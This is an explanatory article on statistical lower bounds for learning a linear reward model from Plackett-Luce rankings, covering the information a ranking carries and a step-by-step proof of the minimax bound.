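# Lower bounds on learning a linear reward from Plackett-Luce rankings

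## The problem: recovering a reward from rankings

Reward learning from rankings means estimating how much a person values each of several options, using only the person's rankings of them. Developers of large language models use it to train chatbots, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. People rank a model's answers, and the developer fits a scoring function (a reward model) to the rankings, then trains the language model further to produce answers with high scores. Human rankings are slow and expensive to collect. A lower bound on the number needed is a proof that, with fewer rankings, no possible method of analysis can guarantee a given accuracy.

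Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, in words a ten-year-old can follow. The person sees four answers. A is short and correct, B is correct but full of jargon, C repeats the common mistake that the sky reflects the sea, and D is a refusal. The person ranks them A, B, C, D, and the learner sees only this order. It is one of 24 possible orders and settles all six pairwise comparisons, but it doesn't show whether A is much better than B or only slightly better. The learner can recover these differences from many rankings because people are inconsistent, and they reverse close calls more often than clear ones.

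### From rewards to rankings

The Plackett-Luce model is a precise account of that inconsistency. Each option has a reward r, a number the learner cannot see. The person picks a favourite from the whole list, with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks a favourite from what remains by the same rule, and so on down to the last option. For three options the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

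P(A, B, C) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B) + exp r(C)] × exp r(B) / [exp r(B) + exp r(C)].

If we leave out the refusal and give A, B and C the rewards 1, 0 and −1, their exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 4.086. The person picks A first with probability 2.718/4.086 = 0.665, and then prefers B to C with probability 1/1.368 = 0.731. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, which matches the order of the rewards, is the product of these, 0.486, or slightly less than half. The probabilities of the other five rankings can be calculated the same way.

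| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 |

With only two options on the list, there is a single choice to make, and the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of pairwise comparisons. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, A ranks above B with probability 0.731. In the table, the three rankings that place A above B have probabilities 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, which also add up to 0.731. Under Plackett-Luce, the presence of C does not affect the probability that A ranks above B. This property, known as Luce's choice axiom, is a strong assumption about people.

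Rankings reveal only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward multiplies every numerator and denominator by exp(5), which cancels and leaves all six probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the rewards 1, 0, −1 from 6, 5, 4. Rankings do depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling 1, 0, −1 to 2, 0, −2 raises the probability of A, B, C from 0.486 to 0.763, a change that a learner would detect with enough rankings.

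### A linear reward on fixed features

If every answer had its own unrelated reward, rankings of old answers would teach the learner nothing about new ones. The usual remedy is to describe each pair of prompt x and answer a by a known list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(x, a), and to assume that the reward is linear in it:

r(x, a) = φ(x, a) · θ.

The parameter vector θ also has d entries and is the same for all prompts and answers. Learning the reward now means learning θ. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when K = 2, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors.

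Theorists also limit the size of both vectors. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that φ has length at most 1 and θ length at most B. Every reward then lies between −B and B, so two rewards differ by at most 2B. With B = 1, a person prefers the better of two answers with probability at most 0.88, even when the rewards are as far apart as possible.

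Like the common shift, a component of θ that never affects the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt can't be recovered from rankings. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) deals with this by requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero, which rules out adding the same constant to all of them.

In a language model, φ usually comes from the network itself. It is the output of the last hidden layer, which describes the prompt and answer together and would normally feed into the final layer that predicts the next word. The dimension d is then the width of the network, which Liu and colleagues list as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The theory holds φ fixed and treats only θ as unknown, but in practice φ is often not fixed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that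 InstructGPT's developers could keep training φ while fitting the reward, but they fix it to keep their analysis simple.

### The query protocol and two measures of error

Lee and colleagues model learning as T rounds. In each round, a prompt arrives at random from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. The learner chooses a list of between two and K answers from a larger set, and the person ranks the whole list according to the Plackett-Luce model with the true θ. After round T, the learner outputs a policy, which assigns an answer to every prompt. This is adaptive querying, because each list may depend on all earlier rankings. Zhu and colleagues study the other common setting, in which the learner receives a fixed dataset of prompts, lists and rankings that has already been collected.

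Depending on the purpose, we can judge the learner by its parameter error or its suboptimality gap. The parameter error is the squared distance between the estimate θ̂ and the true θ, ‖θ̂ − θ‖². The suboptimality gap measures how much reward a policy loses by acting on the estimate. It is the true reward of the best answer minus that of the answer the policy gives, averaged over prompts.

An estimate with a much larger parameter error can still have a smaller gap. Suppose A, B and C each have their own feature, so that θ = (1, 0, −1) lists their rewards. The estimate (3, 0, −3) has a parameter error of 8, but a policy that follows it picks A and has a gap of 0. The estimate (0.4, 0.5, −0.9) has a parameter error of 0.62, but its policy picks B and has a gap of 1. When φ has length at most 1, a small enough parameter error does guarantee a small gap, because an estimate at distance δ from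 θ misjudges each answer's reward by at most δ, so a policy that picks the highest estimated reward has a gap of at most 2δ.

### What a lower bound means: the case of a coin

For a given class of possible truths, a minimax lower bound is a level that every method's expected error reaches or exceeds on at least one truth in the class. Which truth that is can depend on the method. No single truth could give a positive bound for every method, because a method that always guesses that truth has no error on it.

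The simplest example is a coin that is either fair or lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε. How many flips n are needed to tell which it is and be right at least 99% of the time in either case?

The standard tool is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily data from one distribution P can be told apart from data from another, Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is the average amount by which one observation from P favours P over Q on a logarithmic scale, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For two coins with heads probabilities p and q, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give the limits

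2(p − q)² ≤ KL ≤ (p − q)² / [q(1 − q)].

With q = 1/2 and p = 1/2 + ε, the divergence per flip lies between 2ε² and 4ε². For ε = 0.01 it is 0.0002.

The divergence adds up over independent flips, so it is at most 4nε² after n flips. By Pinsker's inequality, if an event has probability P(E) under one distribution and Q(E) under the other, then 2(P(E) − Q(E))² is at most the divergence between them. Let E be the event that the verdict is "biased". A rule that is right 99% of the time returns this verdict with probability at least 0.99 for the biased coin and at most 0.01 for the fair one, a difference of at least 0.98. Hence 2 × 0.98² ≤ 4nε², which means n ≥ 0.48/ε². Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves the same result with a looser constant and notes that the argument covers all decision rules at once.

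About 5.4/ε² flips are enough for 99% reliability if we count heads and place the cut-off halfway, at 1/2 + ε/2. So the lower bound has the right dependence on ε, but its constant is about eleven times too small. This is typical of the technique, so such bounds are more trustworthy for how the required number of samples grows than for its exact value.

A real case shows the rule at work. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested a prediction from physics that a tossed coin lands on its starting side about 51% of the time. Two earlier experimenters had made 40,000 flips and the evidence remained ambiguous. Bartoš and 47 other people made 350,757 flips and found a probability of 0.508, with a 95% interval from 0.506 to 0.509. For ε = 0.008 the halfway rule needs about 85,000 flips, more than the first experiment had and far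 fewer than the second. (The bias varied from person to person, so a single coin with a single ε is a simplification.)

Fisher information measures how precisely one observation pins down an unknown parameter near its true value, rather than how well it separates two candidate values. It is defined as the average squared slope of the log-probability of the data as the parameter changes. For one flip of a coin with heads probability p, it equals 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 4 for a fair coin. Fisher information also adds up over flips, and for large n the standard error of the best estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. *A Tutorial on Fisher Information* (Ly, Marsman and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an experimenter who wants a standard error of at most 0.1 for any p and therefore needs 25 flips, since 1/(2√25) = 0.1.

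For a small change δ in the parameter, the KL divergence is approximately half the Fisher information times δ². For the fair coin, a change of ε gives ½ × 4 × ε² = 2ε², which matches the figure above. When the parameter is a vector such as θ, the Fisher information is a d × d matrix that gives a value for each direction. That value is zero in any direction where changing θ does not change the distribution of the data.

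The outcome of a pairwise comparison is random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in reward. If answer A's reward is 0.1 higher than answer B's, a person prefers A with probability 0.525. Distinguishing this from equal rewards with 99% reliability takes about 8,700 comparisons of the same two answers.

### The central bound

For rankings and a linear reward, the corresponding result is a theorem of Lee and colleagues. Whatever rule the learner uses to choose lists, and whatever policy it outputs after T rankings, there is a θ for which the expected suboptimality gap is at least

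c · d / (K√T),

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d, K or T. The hard cases have a single prompt, answers whose feature vectors fill the unit sphere, and a θ in which every entry is either +μ or −μ, with μ = √(d/(8K²T)). The learner in effect has to guess d signs. As T grows the entries shrink, just as the hardest coin to detect with n flips has a bias of about 1/√n. The theorem requires T ≥ d²/(8K²), which keeps the length of θ at or below 1.

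The proof of this result also gives a lower bound of d²/(32K²T) on the worst-case parameter error. The paper's language model experiments use d = 2,048. With that dimension and lists of K = 4 answers, the theorem begins to apply at T = 32,768 rankings, where the worst-case parameter error is at least 0.25 and the true θ has squared length 1.

Rearranging the central bound shows that guaranteeing a gap of g requires at least a constant times d²/(K²g²) rankings, where d is the number of features and K is the list length. Halving the gap or doubling the number of features quadruples this minimum. Doubling the list length divides it by four.

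The bound describes the worst case. Slivkins notes of a similar bound that a method may still do well on many or most other instances. A developer whose true θ has a few large entries and many zeros may need far fewer rankings. The bound also applies to some harder problems. If the learner must also find φ, the class of possible rewards is larger, and the same limit holds as long as that class contains the hard cases.

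Lee and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that the gap can shrink as lists get longer. A lower bound that falls as the list length K grows is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the smallest achievable gap might not fall at all. Showing that longer lists help requires a method that achieves a smaller gap with them.

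## Measuring how much one ranking reveals

A ranking of K options implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for a list of four and 36 for a list of nine. Longer lists carry more information, but much less than that many separate comparisons would. When the options have nearly equal rewards, a ranking of nine carries about as much information as 12 separate comparisons. Lee and colleagues give the number of implied comparisons as the reason longer lists should speed up learning.

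### Why the implied comparisons overlap

Suppose a person ranks three answers of equal reward, A, B and C. Judging each pair separately could give 2³ = 8 outcomes. Two of these are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A, and the reverse), so no ranking can produce them. If a ranking places A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C adds no information.

Two comparisons from the same ranking can be correlated even when neither determines the other. If A, B and C have equal rewards, A beats each of the others half the time, so in separate judgements it would beat both a quarter of the time. In a ranking, A beats both whenever it comes first, which happens a third of the time. Learning that A beat B therefore makes it more likely that A also beat C.

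An equivalent description of the Plackett-Luce model explains why. The options run a race, and the ranking is the order in which they finish. Each option's finishing time is drawn from an exponential distribution whose rate is the exponential of its reward. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, use this race to connect rankings with ratings on a scale. Each option has a hidden score, minus the logarithm of its finishing time, which equals its reward plus noise with the same distribution for every option. All 36 comparisons in a list of nine depend on nine scores, so noise that raises A's score helps A in all eight of its comparisons.

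Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, use the hidden scores to bound what any method can learn. They consider a learner who sees the scores themselves. The ranking is only the order of the scores, so it can't carry more information than they do. Each score has a Fisher information of 1 about its own reward, whatever that reward is. If the feature vectors have length 1, the K scores together have a total information of K about θ, summed over all directions. The information in a ranking can therefore grow at most in proportion to K, while the number of implied pairs grows like K².

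The order contains only part of the information in the scores. For two options of equal reward, Chen and colleagues find that the information about the difference in reward is 1/2 from very finely graded scores and 1/4 from the order alone.

### The information in a single choice

We can measure the information in a ranking one choice at a time. When j options are left, the person picks option a with probability

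p_a = exp(φ_a · θ) / Σ_b exp(φ_b · θ),

where φ_a is short for φ(x, a) and the sum runs over the j remaining options. The logarithm of p_a is φ_a · θ minus the logarithm of the denominator. Its slope with respect to θ, which we square and average to get the Fisher information, is

φ_a − φ̄, where φ̄ = Σ_b p_b φ_b.

Here φ̄ is the average feature vector of the remaining options, weighted by each option's probability of being picked next. Each choice is evidence that θ points from this average towards the chosen option.

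Because θ is a vector, the squared slope is a matrix, and the information in the choice is

Σ_a p_a (φ_a − φ̄)(φ_a − φ̄)ᵀ.

This is the covariance matrix of the remaining feature vectors. Its value in a given direction is their variance along that direction. If one feature is answer length and all the remaining answers are equally long, the choice reveals nothing about how much the person values length. When the rewards are equal, every p_a is 1/j and the matrix is the ordinary covariance of the j vectors.

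The same matrix is also a sum over pairs of remaining options:

Σ p_a p_b (φ_a − φ_b)(φ_a − φ_b)ᵀ, with each pair counted once.

If only two options are left and their rewards are equal, p_a p_b is 1/4, the familiar value for logistic regression.

### From one choice to the whole ranking

The log-probability of a ranking is the sum of the log-probabilities of its choices. Given the earlier choices, the slope of the next choice's log-probability averages to zero. The cross terms therefore vanish when we square the sum of the slopes and take the average, so the ranking's Fisher information is the sum of the average information from each choice. Each average is over which options are left at that stage. This is easy to compute when all rewards are equal, because every subset of j options is then equally likely to be the one left.

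Take one pair, a and b, from the full list.

- Both options are still available when j are left with probability j(j − 1)/[K(K − 1)].
- If they are, the pair contributes 1/j² times (φ_a − φ_b)(φ_a − φ_b)ᵀ.
- The average contribution of the pair is therefore (j − 1)/[jK(K − 1)] times that matrix.

Adding the matrices (φ_a − φ_b)(φ_a − φ_b)ᵀ over all pairs gives K · S, where S = Σ(φ_a − φ̄)(φ_a − φ̄)ᵀ and φ̄ is now the plain average over the whole list. A choice among j options thus has an average information of

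(1 − 1/j) · S/(K − 1).

The person makes such a choice with K options left, then K − 1, and so on down to two. The total is

I(0) = (K − H_K)/(K − 1) · S, with H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

The zero stands for θ = 0, where all rewards are equal. The formula is a good approximation when the rewards differ by much less than 1.

For K = 2, H_K is 3/2 and the factor in front of S is 1/2. S is half of (φ_A − φ_B)(φ_A − φ_B)ᵀ, so the information is 1/4 of that matrix, as it should be. Hajek and colleagues derive the same expression for the case in which every item has its own reward. Zhu and colleagues give a general formula that also covers unequal rewards, but the printed version is too large by a factor of two because it counts A with B and B with A separately. For K = 2, it gives 1/2 instead of 1/4.

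The trace of the matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the total information over all d directions, so we can use it to compare list lengths. If the feature vectors have length 1 and average to zero over the list, S has trace K, and the ranking has trace K(K − H_K)/(K − 1). If the person instead judged every pair independently, the trace would be K²/4. The last column of the table gives the number of independent comparisons of random pairs from the same list that carry as much information as the ranking. This number is 2(K − H_K) for any features.

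| List length K | Implied pairs | Trace for the ranking | Trace if all pairs were independent | Equivalent number of independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.56 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 21 | 5.14 | 12.25 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 6.94 | 20.25 | 12.3 |

In a list of four, an implied comparison is worth 64% of an independent one. In a list of nine it is worth 34%, and for long lists the share falls like 4/K. The information in the whole ranking still rises with every added option. It grows almost in proportion to K, as the oracle argument allows. (The central bound is more generous to long lists, because the KL lemma in its proof allows the information to grow like K². This keeps the bound valid but may make it lower than necessary.)

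For K = 9, the trace of a ranking is 6.94 times that of comparing two answers with exactly opposite feature vectors, which has trace 1. The same ranking has the trace of 12.3 comparisons between two answers drawn from the list of nine, because those answers are closer together on average and comparing them has a trace of only 0.56. A learner who shows only two answers can choose an opposite pair, so the benefit of a longer list depends on how well the learner could have chosen the pairs.

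A large trace also doesn't guarantee that the data cover every direction. K feature vectors differ from their average in at most K − 1 independent directions, and a ranking of them gives no information about the others. With d = 2,048 and lists of four, covering every direction takes at least 683 rankings.

A simulation by Hajek and colleagues agrees with the formula. They generated complete rankings of 1,024 items, cut them into lists of a fixed length and estimated the rewards from these lists. Each item appeared equally often at every list length, so there were more lists when the lists were shorter. With equal rewards, going from the longest lists down to pairs raised the squared error about fourfold, as the table's last column predicts. A long ranking of K items is worth nearly 2K independent comparisons, but cutting it into pairs that share no item leaves only K/2.

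Chen and colleagues note that the complete set of pairwise comparisons from a ranking contains exactly the same information as the ranking. However, Han and Xu (2023) point out in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* that treating those pairs as independent breaks an identity behind the usual error bars. For a correct likelihood, the average curvature equals the variance of the slope, so the precision of the estimate can be calculated from the curvature. With split pairs from lists of K items with equal rewards, the variance of the slope is (K + 1)/3 times the curvature. Error bars calculated from the curvature are then too narrow by the square root of that ratio, a factor of 1.3 for lists of four and 1.8 for lists of nine.

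### Naming the winner or the best few

A person who names only the best option makes only the first choice in a ranking. With equal rewards, that choice has information S/K. If the features have unit length and average to zero, this matrix has trace 1 regardless of the list's length, so picking the best of nine answers gives the same total information as choosing between two opposite ones.

The trace of the information in one choice is the average squared distance of the features from their mean. For feature vectors of length at most 1, this trace is at most 1, whatever the rewards. A person who orders the best m options makes m choices, so the trace is at most m for top-m feedback and at most K − 1 for a full ranking.

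With equal rewards, top-m feedback comes close to its limit when m is well below K:

| List length K | Winner only | Best two in order | Best three in order | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.89 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.97 | 2.91 | 5.14 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.95 | 6.94 |

Later choices give less information because fewer options are left and their features vary less around their own average. In a list of nine, the trace is 0.98 for the second choice, 0.90 for the fifth, and 0.56 for the last, which is between the two remaining options. Han and Xu show that each further place in the ranking still adds some information about an option's reward when the rewards are unequal.

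Longer lists make winner feedback slightly more informative if the learner can't choose options with opposite features. When the feature vectors are perpendicular, as they are when every option has its own reward, the trace is 1 − 1/K, which rises from 0.5 for a pair to 0.89 for a list of nine. The trace for the full ranking rises from 0.5 to 6.17 over the same range.

### When rewards lie far apart

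So far the rewards have been nearly equal, which is the most informative case for a comparison of two given options. If one option is much better, the person almost always prefers it, and a small change in its reward hardly affects the choice. For a pair whose rewards differ by g, the factor 1/4 becomes p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better option wins. This is also the slope of the logistic curve at g, the rate at which p changes with g.

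| Gap in reward | Probability that the better option wins | Logistic slope p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to match one at gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 38 |

When two options differ in reward by 5, a comparison reliably shows which is better but gives little information about how much better it is. Distinguishing a gap of 0 from a gap of 0.5 with 99% reliability takes about 350 comparisons. Distinguishing 5 from 5.5 takes about 17,000, because the only evidence is how often the worse option wins, which falls from 0.67% to 0.41%.

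When one answer is much better than the rest, a full ranking loses a smaller share of its information than a single choice does. Suppose one of four answers has a reward 5 higher than the others, which are equally good, and the four feature vectors are equally far apart. The information from naming the best answer then has a trace of only 0.05, down from 1 when all four rewards are equal, because the outcome is almost certain in advance. The trace for the full ranking falls only from 2.56 to 1.59, because the person still has to rank the three equally good answers.

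Calculating such figures requires averaging over the options that might be left at each stage. Han and Xu say that the number of operations their formula needs for full rankings is a multiple of K!, and they avoid using it in a study of horse races with up to 14 horses. With 14 horses, K! is about 87 billion. But the information in a choice depends only on which options remain, so the calculation only has to track the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sets of remaining horses, rather than every order in which the others could have left.

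The falling slope is the reason why many guarantees for learning methods contain a factor exponential in B, the limit on the length of θ. Such a guarantee has to hold for every θ in the class and every list in the data. The simplest proof replaces the slope of each comparison by the smallest one possible. The largest possible gap is 2B, so the smallest slope is

γ = 1/(2 + exp(2B) + exp(−2B)),

which is close to exp(−2B) when B is large. In the guarantee by Zhu and colleagues for split pairs, the number of rankings needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/γ². Raising B from 1 to 2.5, so that the largest gap rises from 2 to 5, multiplies this number by about 250.

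Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for the full Plackett-Luce likelihood has γ = exp(−4B) and an extra factor of K⁴ in the number of rankings needed, so it weakens as lists get longer. Longer rankings carry more information, however, and Zhu and colleagues consider the dependence on K likely to be loose. Lee and colleagues list two further guarantees with factors of exp(B) and K³ in the error, and their own method avoids the exponential factor in the leading term.

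The exponential factors are a poor guide to the error on typical data. Hajek and colleagues repeated their simulation with rewards spread evenly between −2 and 2. Using pairs instead of the longest lists raised the squared error about sixfold, compared with fourfold when rewards were equal. The wider spread thus made the increase about 1.5 times as large. Their theoretical bound on the squared error for pairs grows by a factor of roughly 600,000 when the rewards change from equal to spread out.

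The loss is modest because it depends on the average slope. For two rewards drawn at random between −2 and 2, the average is 0.166, and the maximum slope of 0.25 is 1.5 times that. The slope falls to 0.018 at a gap of 4, but few pairs are that far apart. A dataset loses little information to large gaps if most of its lists contain answers of similar quality, but it can lose nearly all of it if most lists pair good answers with obviously bad ones.

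### The counting limit

Counting a ranking's possible outcomes gives a cruder limit on what it can reveal. K options have K! orders, so one ranking can reveal at most log₂(K!) bits. This is 1 bit for a pair, 4.6 bits for four options and 18.5 bits for nine. A learner that has to find d unknown signs, as in the hard cases behind the central bound, needs d bits and so at least d/log₂(K!) rankings. For d = 2,048, that is 447 rankings of four options or 111 rankings of nine.

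This limit is correct, but in the hard cases the learner needs far more rankings than it implies. The rewards in those cases are so close together that all K! orders are almost equally likely whichever signs are true. The ranking therefore has nearly maximal entropy, but almost all of that entropy is noise. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, makes the same distinction for pairwise labels. If a person ignores the difference between two answers and chooses by tossing a fair coin, the label has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about the reward.

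Suppose A's reward is either 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower than B's, with equal chances, and the learner wants to know which. A wins a comparison with probability 0.525 in the first case and 0.475 in the second, so one comparison reveals about 0.0018 bits. The answer is one bit, so counting alone would only show that the learner needs at least one comparison. Xing proves that the number of comparisons must grow like 1/δ² when the two possible gaps are +δ and −δ. For δ = 0.1 and 99% reliability, this lower bound is 384 comparisons, and a majority vote needs about 2,200.

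The same calculation works for a ranking of four answers in the hard cases. For small rewards, the information a ranking gives about the signs is about half the trace of I(0) times the square of one entry of θ. With d = 2,048 and θ of length 1, each squared entry is 1/2,048. Even with well-spread features, the first ranking then reveals about 0.0009 bits about all the signs together, roughly one five-thousandth of the 4.6-bit limit from counting.

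The two measures also differ for winner feedback. Choosing the best of nine items has nine possible outcomes, so it could provide up to 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pair. But the maximum trace of its Fisher information is 1, the same as for a pair. Having more possible outcomes helps only if their probabilities depend on θ.

The number of possible orders becomes the binding limit on what a ranking reveals when the person hardly ever makes a mistake. If the rewards of four answers were very far apart and all 24 orders were equally likely beforehand, a ranking would reveal nearly the full 4.6 bits. When B is small, the limit on the length of θ prevents such large gaps. With B = 1, a single comparison can reveal at most 0.47 bits, because even in the clearest comparison the person picks the lower-reward answer 12% of the time.

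## Proving the lower bound step by step

Lee and colleagues prove the central bound in two parts. Theorem F.1 establishes that, after T rankings, every estimator has at least a certain expected parameter error for some θ. Theorem 3 turns this into a bound on the suboptimality gap. The proof follows a six-step procedure that also works for other kinds of feedback, and only the fourth step depends on the Plackett-Luce model. The running example below has d = 100 features, lists of K = 4 answers and T = 1,000 rankings.

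### Step 1: choose the hard cases

The hard cases are the ones described for the central bound. They have one prompt, a full unit sphere of answers, and a θ in which each entry is +μ or −μ. The learner knows all of this, including μ, but not the signs. With 100 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sign patterns.

One prompt is enough because a method that works for every distribution of prompts must also work when every prompt is the same. The answers' features cover the whole sphere, so the learner can compare any directions and the noise in the rankings is the only obstacle. The unique best answer is then the one whose features point along θ. The entries of θ all have the same size, so their signs are equally hard to find and every θ has length √d·μ, which is also the reward of the best answer.

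The proof uses 2ᵈ candidate truths, rather than the two in the coin example, because two would give a weaker bound. With only v and −v as candidates, the learner could use every list to test the direction that separates them. It would succeed once the length of v was well above 1/(K√T), so the bound on the gap would be of that order, without the factor d. In the running example, that bound would be about a hundred times weaker.

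*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) classifies the standard techniques by how they arrange the candidates. Le Cam's method compares two candidates, Assouad's places them at the corners of a hypercube, as this proof does, and Fano's places them at the corners of a simplex. The paper gives the example of linear bandits, where the learner tries one option at a time and sees a noisy reward that is linear in the option's features. Getting within ε of the best option takes on the order of d²/ε² trials. A modern extension of Le Cam's method to interactive learning gives a lower bound of only d/ε², and the usual proofs of the full bound use Assouad's or Fano's method.

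### Step 2: turn parameter error into wrong signs

The parameter error is the sum of (θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)² over the d entries. If θ̂ᵢ has the wrong sign, it lies more than μ away from θᵢ. The parameter error is therefore at least μ² times the number of wrong signs, even if the estimator returns entries other than ±μ.

Lee and colleagues count an estimated entry as wrong only if its sign is opposite to that of the true entry. An entry of exactly zero should also count as wrong, because it is also μ away from the truth. Otherwise, an estimator that always returns the zero vector makes no mistakes, and the lemma in step 3 is false for it. Counting zeros as wrong fixes the lemma and changes nothing else in the proof.

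The theorem is about the worst θ, but an average is easier to handle. The largest of the 2ᵈ expected errors is at least their average, so we can bound the average instead, by supposing that a fair coin decides each sign. The learner must then guess d coin flips from the rankings, and without any data it gets half of them wrong on average.

### Step 3: bound the number of wrong signs

Take the sign of θ₁. Let P₊ be the distribution of everything the learner sees in T rounds if θ₁ = +μ, and P₋ the distribution if θ₁ = −μ, with the other signs random in both cases. The two cases are equally likely, so the learner gets this sign wrong with probability at least

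½ (1 − D₁), where D₁ = P₊(θ̂₁ > 0) − P₋(θ̂₁ > 0).

If the data do not depend on the sign, D₁ is 0 and the learner is wrong half the time. As with the coin, Pinsker's inequality bounds D₁² above by half the KL divergence between P₊ and P₋.

The other signs work the same way. The average of the differences Dᵢ is at most the square root of the average of their squares, so the expected number of wrong signs is at least

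(d/2) · [1 − √((D₁² + … + D_d²)/d)].

The proof takes squares because the KL divergence limits D², not D. Suppose the squares for 100 signs can add up to at most 25. No single square can exceed 1, so a learner that makes 25 signs certain uses up the total and must guess the other 75, getting 37.5 wrong on average. Splitting the total evenly gives D = 0.5 for every sign and only 25 wrong on average. The formula assumes this even split, which is the best the learner can do.

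It remains to bound the divergence over T rounds by adding up the rounds. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, does this in a lemma for a different problem, finding the lowest point of an unknown function from noisy measurements of its height. In the notation used here, the expected number of wrong signs is at least

(d/2) · [1 − √((1/d) Σᵢ Σₜ Uₜᵢ)].

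Uₜᵢ is the largest possible KL divergence between the distributions of the answer in round t under θᵢ = +μ and θᵢ = −μ, when the other signs and all earlier answers are the same in both cases. Shamir notes that the argument is close to the proof of Assouad's lemma. The formula omits the factor of ½ from Pinsker's inequality, so it is slightly weaker than its proof allows.

### Why adaptive querying does not break the lemma

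If the learner fixed all its lists in advance, the rankings would be independent given θ, and their divergences would add up. But an adaptive learner chooses each list based on earlier rankings, which depend on θ.

The divergences still add up. The probability of a complete record of lists and rankings is a product with two factors for each round: the probability that the learner shows this list given what it has seen so far, and the probability that the person ranks the list this way. Only the second factor depends on θ, so the first cancels when we compare two values of θ. The divergence between the two distributions of the record is therefore the expected sum, over the rounds, of the divergence for the list that the learner shows.

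Step 4 will show that for any list, the divergences for all d signs add up to at most 2K²μ². An adaptive learner can switch from signs that have become clear to doubtful ones, but it can't raise this total. Picking lists at random doesn't help either, because a learner that does so is a mixture of deterministic learners, and the bound on the average error holds for each of them.

Shamir took the idea from *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, in which Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011) study how to recover a mostly-zero signal from noisy linear measurements. They explain that the more familiar approach, bounding the mutual information between the signal and all the measurements, is difficult here because it requires knowing how strongly each measurement responds to the signal. An adaptive learner chooses its measurements using earlier answers, so that strength depends on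 the signal in a way that is hard to bound for all strategies at once. They avoid the problem by testing the signal's entries one at a time, and prove that, in the worst case, adaptive measurements reduce the squared error by at most a logarithmic factor compared with random measurements fixed in advance. For the hardest signals, the learner has used up its measurements by the time it locates the nonzero entries.

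The lemma as Shamir states it has a gap when queries are adaptive, because Uₜᵢ is a maximum taken separately for each sign. Suppose the learner uses its second list to test sign 1 after one outcome of the first round and sign 2 after another. The maximum for sign 1 comes from the first outcome and the maximum for sign 2 from the second, so their sum counts two lists when the learner shows only one. In later rounds, when the learner could be testing any of the d signs, the sum can be up to d times too large. The limit of 2K²μ² applies to a single list, so it doesn't apply to this sum.

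Averaging instead of taking the maximum closes the gap. Pinsker's inequality holds for the KL divergence in either order, KL(P₊, P₋) or KL(P₋, P₊), so it also holds for the average of the two. The first is an average over records with θᵢ = +μ and the second over records with θᵢ = −μ. If we also average over the other signs, the result is an average over all 2ᵈ sign patterns, and it is the same average whichever sign i we started from. We can then add up the d signs for each list the learner actually shows, and average afterwards. This gives

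D₁² + … + D_d² ≤ K²μ²T.

That is half of the 2K²μ²T that Lee and colleagues use, because the calculation keeps Pinsker's factor of ½. Their published bound therefore still holds.

### Step 4: bound what one list can reveal

The next lemma of Lee and colleagues limits the KL divergence between the rankings of a list S under two parameter vectors θ and θ′:

KL ≤ (K/2) · Σ (φ_a · (θ′ − θ))², where the sum runs over the options a in S.

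To prove it, take one stage of the ranking and write δ for θ′ − θ. The log-probability of picking option a is φ_a · θ − f(θ), where f(θ) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(φ_b · θ) over the remaining options b. Changing θ to θ′ lowers this log-probability by

f(θ′) − f(θ) − φ_a · δ.

A Taylor expansion of f around θ has a first-order term φ̄ · δ, where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the remaining options, weighted by their probabilities under θ. The divergence is the average of the expression above over the person's choice, and the average of φ_a · δ is also φ̄ · δ. The first-order terms cancel, and what remains is

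½ δᵀCδ.

C is the covariance matrix of the remaining feature vectors, evaluated at some parameter between θ and θ′. The same matrix gave the Fisher information of a single choice. So δᵀCδ is the variance of φ_a · δ, which is at most the average of (φ_a · δ)². That average is at most the sum of (φ_a · δ)² over the whole list, a loose bound because it replaces every probability by 1. A ranking has at most K stages, which gives the factor K/2.

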